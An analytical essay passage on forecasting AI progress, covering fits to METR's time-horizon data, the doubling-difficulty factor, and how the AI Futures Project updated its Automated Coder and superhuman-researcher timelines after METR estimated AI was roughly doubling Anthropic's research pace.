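The noise correction hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it would change the recent trend, unlike a correction that scales every horizon by the same factor. For example, if the measured horizon rises tenfold in a year, its doubling time is 3.6 months. Lowering only the last reading by 36% lengthens the doubling time to 4.5 months.

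### From the growth rate to the growth curve

All of this assumes a constant growth rate. Suppose the horizon doubles 3 times in one year and 4 times in the next. The toy forecaster treats the difference as luck and expects 3.4 doublings in the third year. Someone who believes in steady acceleration expects 5. Someone who thinks a new training method permanently raised the rate expects 4, and someone who thinks the method's gains are nearly exhausted expects fewer than 3. Representing this disagreement requires a prior on the shape of the growth curve, not just on a constant rate.

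*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) is the most direct attempt to learn the curve from METR's data. It uses an item response model, a standard tool for scoring exams. The model gives each AI an ability and each task a difficulty and a slope, and has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Average task difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, but tasks of the same length can differ, and Moss found that they differ a lot. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as difficult for an AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

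Ability then follows one of four curves over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a curve that levels off. Because difficulty is related to the logarithm of human time, a straight line for ability means exponential growth in the horizon. With data up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025), all four curves fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, which Moss considered too little to choose between them.

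The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The forecasts differ much more. The table gives the mean date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length. It also gives the 95% interval for the date at which the horizon reaches 125 years, a threshold that Moss associates with fully automated coding. The last column gives the average doubling time between the two dates.

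| Ability curve | One month | 125 years | Doubling time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) | 4.4 months |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) | 2.7 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) | 2.4 months |

Switching from a straight line to a quadratic moves the predicted date of reaching 125 years by 31 months, slightly more than the full width of the straight line's 95% interval. That interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes the straight line is correct. The leveling-off curve almost never reaches one month, let alone 125 years.

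Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, called a singularity. The posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior, which means the data contained almost no information about it. Quoting the posterior alone would make the date look like an estimate from METR's measurements, when it came from the prior. Moss had let the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code choose the priors, judged their choices reasonable, and did no sensitivity analysis, reasoning that there was a lot of data. That is a fair argument for the doubling time, but not for the singularity date.

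### Replies and refits

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the measurements go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves would fit the early years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the full history. They still scored within about three points of each other, but models older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve matched well.

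More history helps only if the same process was at work throughout, so choosing where to start is another prior assumption. Practical problems also limit the choice. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models when it introduced a larger task suite in January 2026, partly because some old models were no longer available and others, such as GPT-2, could not easily use the new tools.

A kink in the trend suggests fitting two straight lines on a log scale, with a breakpoint between them. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since, and expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A reader of Moss's post later fitted a breakpoint and also found it in early 2024. In that fit, the second slope was more than seven times as steep as the first, compared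 with about twice as steep in the essay, but the first slope is hard to estimate with so few early models. When weights were chosen for held-out prediction, the bent line received 64% of the weight, although it fit only slightly better than the straight one.

A breakpoint and a quadratic can describe the same speed-up but lead to different forecasts, because the doubling time stays at its new value after a breakpoint but keeps falling on a quadratic. The latest reported doubling time, 3.6 months, is just below Moss's interval for a straight line. That slightly favors acceleration, but METR has also added much longer tasks, which could account for some of the change.

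Kwa and Barry also disputed Moss's claim that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold. Moss distinguished the length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for that length from the length at which it averages 80% over all tasks of that length, which is a stricter test. For one recent model, the first definition gave about 110 minutes and the second 5, compared with METR's 42. Kwa pointed out that METR's method was closer to the second, and Moss withdrew the statement that it used the first. Barry agreed that the second definition is the right one, but his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

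Even so, the disputed definitions change the 125-year date at 80% success by only 20 months for the straight line and 10 months for the quadratic. Growth makes up a tenfold error in the level in 3.3 doublings, so such an error can matter less than a small disagreement about curvature.

### Whether each doubling gets easier

The AI Futures Model describes curvature with the doubling difficulty growth factor, the ratio of the progress needed for one doubling of the horizon to the progress needed for the previous doubling. If the factor is 1, every doubling needs the same amount of progress. Each doubling needs less than the last when the factor is below 1, so the horizon grows superexponentially even if the underlying progress is steady.

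With steady progress, if the next doubling takes T months and the factor is r, then n doublings take

T·(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

When r is below 1, the total time never exceeds T/(1 − r), however many doublings occur, so the horizon becomes infinite at that time. The table assumes that the horizon starts at 40 hours and that the next doubling takes 3.6 months. It counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000 hours.

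| Factor r | Months until one month | Months until 125 years | Months until infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6.8 | 21 | 24 |
| 0.92 | 7.1 | 29 | 45 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 45 | never |
| 1.08 | 7.7 | 74 | never |

The dates implied by the four values differ by less than a month over the next two doublings, which is far too little to detect with present measurements, but by more than four years over the next thirteen or so. With a factor of 0.92, the horizon becomes infinite at about the time that exponential growth would reach a horizon of 125 years.

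The effect can be even larger in the AI Futures Model. Kwa notes in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) that this one parameter can move the arrival of the first Automated Coder, an AI that could take over all the coding at an AI company, anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The full model also accounts for automation speeding up research, so uncertainty about the returns to research widens the range of dates further.

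The best argument for a factor below 1 is that an artificial general intelligence could do any task a human can, however long, and so would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is possible, growth must eventually be superexponential. Kwa accepts this as a good argument. It implies that the factor falls below 1 at some point, but not that it already has or that it stays constant.

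In 2025, *AI 2027* added that a person who can carry out a one-month project probably needs to learn little to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require new abilities. For AI, it is also plausible that doubling the length of a longer project is harder, because good examples of year-long projects are much rarer in training data than examples of hour-long ones, and long projects usually depend on other people. METR's original tasks are all self-contained, so, as Kwa points out, it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon would be working alone or with feedback from a manager.

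The third argument is that doubling times have already shortened, from 7.6 months (threefold growth a year) to 3.6 months (tenfold). Suppose this happened smoothly as the horizon rose from about 3 seconds for GPT-2, through 4 minutes for GPT-4, to 40 hours. The midpoints of the two periods are then almost eight doublings apart, and halving the doubling time between them requires a factor of about 0.91 per doubling. If the change was instead a single break in 2024, the factor was 1 both before and after. The same history is therefore consistent with either value, depending on the assumed curve. The speed-up is also uncertain. Kwa reports a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longest tasks lack human baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

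The first *AI 2027* forecast shows how easily a sensitivity check can miss the important assumption. In its superexponential version, the first doubling of the horizon took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 0.9 times as long as the one before, with no uncertainty around the 0.9. The horizon therefore became infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. An analyst who varied only the starting horizon would have concluded that the forecast was robust. The forecasters later replaced the fixed 0.9 with a range.

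### The case for a plateau

In February, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that the data support a slowdown as well as they support exponential growth. A single technology often follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then flattens. In the paper's model, AI capability is the product of two such technologies, the base language model and the reasoning training that OpenAI's o1 introduced in September 2024. As one flattens, the next can keep overall capability growing roughly exponentially.

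This makes continued exponential growth depend on further well-timed breakthroughs. The past trend can't show whether they will come, because a series of well-timed breakthroughs would have produced the same trend as steady exponential growth would. The argument can be read as a conditional forecast that capability will level off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues dated the inflection point, where growth in hours starts to slow, to November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Their projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened.

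Ge and colleagues also fitted a single sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found an inflection point of June 6, 2025. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favors the sigmoid because it measures errors in minutes, while METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes adds 188 to the total squared error, while a tenfold error on GPT-2's 3 seconds adds 0.2. The test therefore mostly measures the fit to the last few models. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they had no held-out data.

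The single sigmoid has since failed. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the sigmoid's mid-2025 inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling could not be much above four and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published 11 days after the preprint's date, was 12 hours, and even the lower end of the interval that Cotra reports, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. The sigmoid also failed on growth rate, which is a test that doesn't depend on the level. A sigmoid's proportional growth rate at its inflection point is half its early value, so doubling times should have become twice as long by mid-2025, but they had become shorter.

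The plateau that the two-technology version predicted for the second half of 2026 has not appeared in METR's data either. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in November on tasks that a computer can check. Moss's leveling-off curve is harder to rule out because it flattens on the scale of ability instead of hours. The working-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra is still short of a month, which this curve almost never reaches.

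Results on other kinds of work are weaker. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. There are no earlier scores to compare these results with, so they show that performance is low but not whether it has plateaued. The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal horizon between June and October is more direct evidence of a slowdown in practical work, although it covers only four months. A forecaster could reasonably put more weight on a plateau for research judgement than for programming.

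### Whether equal steps on the chart are equal gains

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 critique concerns the vertical axis. METR's method assumes that every doubling of a task's human time makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty rises by close to the same amount with each doubling, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates scored better than a version of METR's method on all 12 of their held-out tests.

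In its strongest form, the critique implies that an AI crossing the flat region gains almost four doublings with little improvement in ability. A growth rate estimated from those years would overstate progress, and extrapolating it would produce forecasts that are too high. The finding also conflicts with the doubling difficulty factor's assumption that difficulty changes by a constant ratio from one doubling to the next. Measured difficulty drops for a few doublings and then returns to normal, so outside the flat region a factor near 1 describes the data better than a steady decline.

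If crossing the flat region had caused the recent growth, the trend should have slowed once leading models passed 30 minutes. But they were past two hours by August 2025, and the horizon has kept doubling every four months or less. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend, and for the strongest AIs their curves nearly match the simpler ones. When they plotted their estimates of ability directly, rescaled to minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's chart (R² of 0.996). METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its horizon estimates are wrong.

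Their warning about longer tasks is harder to test. Their data stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason for longer tasks to follow the same pattern. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its spring task suite. The new suite has tasks that would take humans far longer, but nobody has published a similar analysis of difficulty for the range where the longest horizons now fall. If that range has a flat region of its own, the latest growth is partly an artifact. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the full title of their November update that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

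### Showing how much the prior matters

Reporting results under several priors takes little extra computation, because an analyst can reuse the same simulation runs. To switch priors, she multiplies each run's weight by the new prior density divided by the old one. For the two uniform priors at the start of this section, 1,000 draws made for one give an effective sample size of about 420 under the other. If the effective sample size falls too low, she needs new draws.

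The alternatives should be priors that informed people hold, and they should differ in the parameter that affects the answer most. Each prior is easier to judge when converted into a forecast. For example, starting from a 40-hour horizon, a constant doubling time below 4 months means reaching a 125-year horizon within about 50 months. Many people with no opinion about the probability density of a doubling time can say whether they would give that forecast a 20% or a 60% chance.

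Plotting the prior and posterior on one chart shows which parameters the data informed. The contraction, one minus the ratio of posterior to prior variance, summarizes how much the data narrowed each estimate. It is 0.8 for the toy model's growth rate after one year's gain, and would be close to zero for Moss's singularity date. When the contraction is low, readers should treat the estimate as the forecaster's opinion. A parameter with low contraction can still be important, as the doubling difficulty factor is.

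Uncertainty about the curve calls for model averaging, in which the analyst gives each curve a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If the curves fit the data equally well, the weights don't change. Otherwise, the size of the change depends on measurement error. For example, a time horizon of five hours at the end of November 2025 would grow to about 18 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and to about 41 hours if it doubled every 4.3 months. A measurement of 40 hours at the end of 2026 would favor the faster rate by about 14 to one if the error were half a doubling, but only by two to one if it were a whole doubling.

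Weighting curves by how well they fit past data can also mislead, because a flexible curve may fit that data well and extrapolate badly. A harder test is to fit each curve without the past year's models, then score its predictions for them. Forecasts published in advance allow the same kind of test. In January, Cotra published a median for the end of 2026, along with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40, so readers can see that a working-week horizon was within her range, near the top.

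An averaged forecast can hide disagreement between the curves behind it. With equal weights on Moss's straight line (exponential growth) and quadratic, the mean date for a 125-year horizon is around March 2031, which is before the straight line's 95% interval begins. Publishing a forecast conditional on each curve, together with the weights, is more informative. A reader who gives exponential growth an 80% chance can then substitute that weight and get a mean date of January 2032.

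## Conditioning the AI Futures Model on a measured speed-up

Weighting several growth curves helps only if one of them is roughly right. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, faced a harder case in November 2026, when METR published an estimate that was very improbable under the group's simulation.

### How the model works

The AI Futures Model simulates research at a leading AI company as a loop:

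1. Human researchers, AI coding labor and compute for experiments combine into research effort.
2. Research effort improves algorithms, although ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more effort than the last.
3. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute.
4. More effective compute makes the AIs better at coding and at research taste, which adds to research effort in the next round.

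Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It matters more later in a simulated history. Once AIs write code quickly, the company runs short of compute for experiments. Faster coding then adds little, but better taste still gets more out of each experiment.

A simulated history first reaches the Automated Coder milestone, when AI can take over all of a company's coding. It reaches the superhuman AI researcher milestone later, when an AI also has the research taste of the best human researcher.

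Before each run, the program draws the parameters from distributions that a forecaster chose partly from data and partly by judgement. Many runs together give a distribution of dates for each milestone and a distribution for the speed-up due to AI in any month. A speed-up of 1.7 means that, with AI's help, the company makes 1.7 months of ordinary progress in one month.

To connect this to benchmarks, the model assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August the project set the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. If the assumption holds, a company that gains points twice as fast takes half as long to increase its effective compute tenfold.

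### The August forecasts

The hardest parameter to choose is the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The forecasters originally set it by extrapolating METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone about six months closer.

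Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 index points. The other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They trusted the uplift extrapolation most because it is clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

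Their simplified version of the uplift method has three parameters. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the gain due to AI, doubles at a constant rate. If U₀ is today's uplift, U* the uplift at the milestone and T the doubling time in months, the wait is

T·log2[(U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

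The table changes one parameter at a time.

| Parameters | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at the milestone | 25 | September 2028 |

The milestone's uplift makes little difference. It is 32 in the full model's median case, and Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because companies can also use AIs for coding that the AIs do less efficiently than humans.

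Today's uplift matters far more, and the evidence on it conflicts. The values of 1.04 and 1.2 come from a METR experiment with software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably biased the result downwards. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

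The value of 4 is the geometric mean of answers to an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company was then using internally. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what question the employees answered and how long they spent on it. Kokotajlo settled on 2 after also considering a private estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the value for AI research labor as a whole at 1.7.

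The same surveys supply the doubling time. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, rose from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months. But Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend on the index, so the forecasters replaced its release date with the date when the trend would have reached the model's level. This lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who felt that uplift was growing more slowly.

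The two surveys are not quite comparable because the earlier figure is a median for people selected as the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the later one is a mean. Lifland and colleagues argue that overestimation by employees has little effect on the doubling time unless the overestimation has grown. That is true if employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor. If they instead exaggerate the uplift itself by 20% each time, the true uplifts are 1.04 and 3.33, and the gain doubled 5.8 times instead of 3.6.

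In the full model, the gain doubles faster as the Automated Coder gets closer, and AI's contribution to research speeds up the growth of effective compute. This is one reason Kokotajlo's overall forecast was six months earlier than his three-parameter result. The table gives all three forecasters' dates for the Automated Coder as of August, after each adjusted the model's output by judgement.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
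|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. The forecasters had not previously agreed on whether to allow for government intervention, so their earlier dates are not strictly comparable with these.

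### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

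The main public evidence of a speed-up is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace in one year.

That interval covers only one way of analyzing the benchmarks. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, 1.9 probably overstates the acceleration. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts that the result carries over easily to messier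 work.

The choice of growth curve matters again here because a jump would raise capability once, whereas a steeper slope would keep adding to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models that METR saw make this hard to believe. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches the points quite well. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos Preview to start helping its developers gives a ratio of 1.69.

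METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check the attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. In a passage of METR's report that dprkay quotes, one Anthropic researcher favored an explanation other than AI, but that explanation is redacted.

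Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly put the acceleration due to AI below a factor of 2. The private version of the company's report gave a central estimate just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The AI Futures Project published its August forecasts without access to any of these private figures.

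### From a twofold pace to a 1.7-fold speed-up

The model's output is the speed-up due to AI, so the forecasters had to remove the part of the acceleration with other causes. Suppose the total pace is A times the historical one, and AI accounts for a share s of the increase. AI alone then gives a speed-up of

1 + s·(A − 1)

The additive formula gives a speed-up of 1.8 with A = 2 and s = 0.8, and 1.72 with the index estimate of A = 1.9. If the causes multiply instead, the speed-up is A^s, which gives 1.74 and 1.67. The forecasters' figure of 1.7 is therefore a fair summary of METR's central estimates, and the choice of formula makes little difference.

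The inputs matter much more.

| Total pace | Share due to AI | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 80% | 2.5 |
| 2.0 | 80% | 1.8 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.1 | 80% | 1.1 |

The lower values would have surprised few people. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. But Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August they had judged that real-world progress was only 70–90% as fast as the scenario's.

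### Keeping the histories that reach 1.7

The forecasters did not change the model or its parameter distributions. They kept only the simulated histories that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, fewer than 400 runs in 10,000 would have reached that level. In the matching histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

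In the median surviving history, the AIs of September 2026 already have the research taste of a median human researcher. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that the best researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. On that estimate, the AIs need two more doublings of taste after September to match the best researcher, and the loop is by then fast enough to produce them in about five months.

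Some outside evidence supports such a high starting point. In the August update, Brendan Halstead mentions that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste. However, those tests use only tasks with checkable answers, so they don't cover choosing a research program for a whole company.

A forecaster who sets a median and a plausible range for each of the model's parameters is thinking mainly about ordinary combinations, but the histories in the 4% tail come from unusual ones. If fast taste growth and a high starting level tend to go together in reality, but the program draws them independently, the surviving histories will contain the wrong mix of the two. Running more simulations would reduce the random error in the February date but not this error.

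### Why a second reading makes the forecast later

Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring both a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and one of 1.7 in November. This made the predicted date later, even though a speed-up of 1.2 means that AI was already helping in May.

A single reading doesn't determine the growth rate. A history can reach 1.7 in November by climbing slowly from a high level or by rising quickly from almost nothing. When the forecasters filtered on the November reading alone, the typical remaining history was climbing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

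The uplift formula can illustrate this if we assume that AI's gain in overall pace (the speed-up minus 1) also grows exponentially. Suppose a typical history that matches only the November value had a speed-up of 1.1 in May. Its gain rose from 0.1 in May to 0.7 in November, doubling every 2.1 months. If the gain had started at 0.2 instead, it would have doubled every 3.3 months. If the milestone of interest comes at a speed-up of 5, the faster history reaches it in April 2027 and the slower one in July.

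The May reading can therefore move the forecast date earlier or later, depending on what the forecaster already knows. A forecaster who expected 1.1 in May and learned at the time that the reading was 1.2 should have moved the date earlier. If they learned this only after seeing November's 1.7, they should move it later.

Two readings determine the growth rate only if both are accurate. In the example, a May speed-up of 1.3 instead of 1.2 would lengthen the doubling time to 4.9 months and delay the milestone by four months, from July to November 2027. Even with people inside the company in the autumn, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 for the total pace, so a May figure accurate to 0.1 seems unlikely.

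The two readings also have to fit the index, which is awkward if the pace has been a constant 1.9 since October 2025. If AI contributed a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, other causes must have contributed about 1.6 in May and only 1.1 in November, fading at just the rate that AI's contribution grew. A simpler history follows from dprkay's guess that the pace was around 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. Other causes would then have contributed 1.25 in May and 1.18 in November, which is close to constant. The pace itself would have been accelerating, though dprkay warns that the error bars are wide enough for the pattern to be noise.

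### Whether methods that agree are independent

The November update also contains several simpler forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Main input | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model, November reading only | METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per index point | Recent uplift, with two assumptions about a year ago | July or December 2027 |
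| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Anthropic's chart | Late 2027 |
| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Assumed software-only singularity | Sometime in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in labor uplift | Anthropic staff's reports | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line taste forecast is September or July depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The forecast from uplift per index point is December if staff reported their uplift accurately, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. Davidson's model puts superintelligence about a year away, and the forecasters infer that a superhuman researcher would come sooner.

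Most of these methods leave out the extra acceleration from further automation, which would make their dates too late. The staff's reports may be too optimistic, which would make the dates based on them too early. The filtered model includes the acceleration from automation, and it is the only one of the six that gives a date in early 2027. It is most similar to the straight-line taste forecast, so the five-to-seven-month gap between them is the best guide to how much of the February date comes from the model's feedback loop and high starting point.

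Five of the six dates fall in 2027. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation chart to nearly full automation by the end of 2027 and took the agreement with other methods as support for that date. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the methods' errors are independent. Most of these methods use data about Anthropic, and much of that data comes from Anthropic itself. If Anthropic's index scores exaggerate real progress, the filtered model and the taste extrapolation will both give dates that are too early.

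Suppose five methods each have a typical error of six months. If the errors are independent, the average of the five has a typical error of 2.7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 5.5 months, which is hardly better than one method alone. Revised forecasts by other people can also have correlated errors. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several that followed METR's report, and their agreement does not confirm the report because it prompted all of them.

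The forecasters had already met this problem in August. Kokotajlo's uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave almost the same date for the Automated Coder. He wrote that the methods agreed independently, because he had guessed their parameters without working out the results, and he became slightly more confident. But he had guessed all the parameters himself, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. It also acknowledges that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift parameters. All three methods also feed into the same simulation, with the same assumptions about compute and research. An error in those assumptions could make all three understate the speed-up and still agree, so nobody could have used their agreement to anticipate what happened in November.

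### Responding to an improbable observation

When an event with a prior probability below 4% seems to have happened, a forecaster can keep only the tail of the prior that is consistent with the event, doubt the measurement, or rebuild the model.

Filtering means accepting the tail. This is correct if the model is sound and the measurement exact, since events with a 4% chance do happen, but METR's estimate is far from exact. Suppose Kokotajlo's distribution for the November speed-up was log-normal, with a median of 1.25 and a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7, and that METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a 90% interval. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the range for the speed-up due to AI is 1.24 to 2.6. Weighting the prior and the measurement by their precision gives a speed-up of about 1.4, and the chance that it exceeds 1.7 rises only from 4% to about 11%.

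Adopting 1.7 therefore means trusting METR far more than the model, which may be right. METR's figure of 2 is a judgement by people who, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected much acceleration. If they already lowered their estimate for that reason, combining it with a skeptical prior would count their skepticism twice.

There are also specific reasons to doubt the 80% share. Tadepalli largely agreed with METR in an earlier explainer but has become less comfortable with that position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that compute for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can expand its experiments without changing how fast its training runs grow. Hiring is another possible cause. As dprkay points out, two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in the report mentioned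 it, and one called it the biggest factor. If these causes explain half of the increase in a doubled pace, AI's contribution is a factor of 1.5, which has a 15% chance under the log-normal prior above. That would be a mild surprise, and the case for changing the model would be much weaker.

Rebuilding becomes attractive if the forecaster was never very sure of the model. Suppose Kokotajlo had given it a 90% chance of being roughly right, with the remaining 10% on some unspecified alternative under which a speed-up of 1.7 by November had a 30% chance. If the speed-up is real, the alternative's weight rises to 45%:

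0.1·0.3 / (0.1·0.3 + 0.9·0.04) = 0.45

A single surprising result turns a small doubt about the model into a large one. The February 2027 date applies only if the model is right, which now has a probability of 55%. A forecast for the other 45% requires specifying an alternative model.

Lifland and colleagues tried to do this by considering changes to both the parameters and the structure of the model, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates is that the model understates how much research speeds up when AIs are close to the Automated Coder level. The explanation matters because different corrections to the model move the date in different directions. If the model does understate this effect, a speed-up of 1.7 doesn't require exceptional research taste. The AIs could then be well below a median researcher, and the superhuman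 researcher would come later than February. If research taste has instead improved faster than the parameters allowed, February may be about right or even late.

The August update had already identified some gaps that pointed towards faster progress. Halstead noted that the model's input data had not changed since the previous December and that he now expected more investment in AI than those data assumed. He also mentioned a rumored backlog of pretraining improvements that could put 2026 above the trend. Because he listed these before the surprise, they are more credible than explanations fitted to it afterwards. Lifland had also raised his median for the rate of improvement in research taste from 2.1 to 2.3, still below Halstead's 2.69 and Kokotajlo's 3.

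Mowshowitz criticizes the prior most strongly. He thinks people who made large updates in November were right to do so, but that needing to make them shows they had been mistaken before. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. His criticism is fair with respect to the system card, but the card came out after the August forecasts. Before then, forecasters had to decide how much to trust the claims of companies that had a financial interest in making them.

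The forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would exist before 2028. Tadepalli's main objection is to the step from the first forecast to the second. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, and the model treats broader expertise as a further milestone on the same path. Many people with long timelines think that progress outside AI research will depend on collecting data in each field. They can accept METR's estimate without changing their forecast for the later milestone, because a speed-up of 1.7 at Anthropic is about equally likely whether or not they are right about the need for data.

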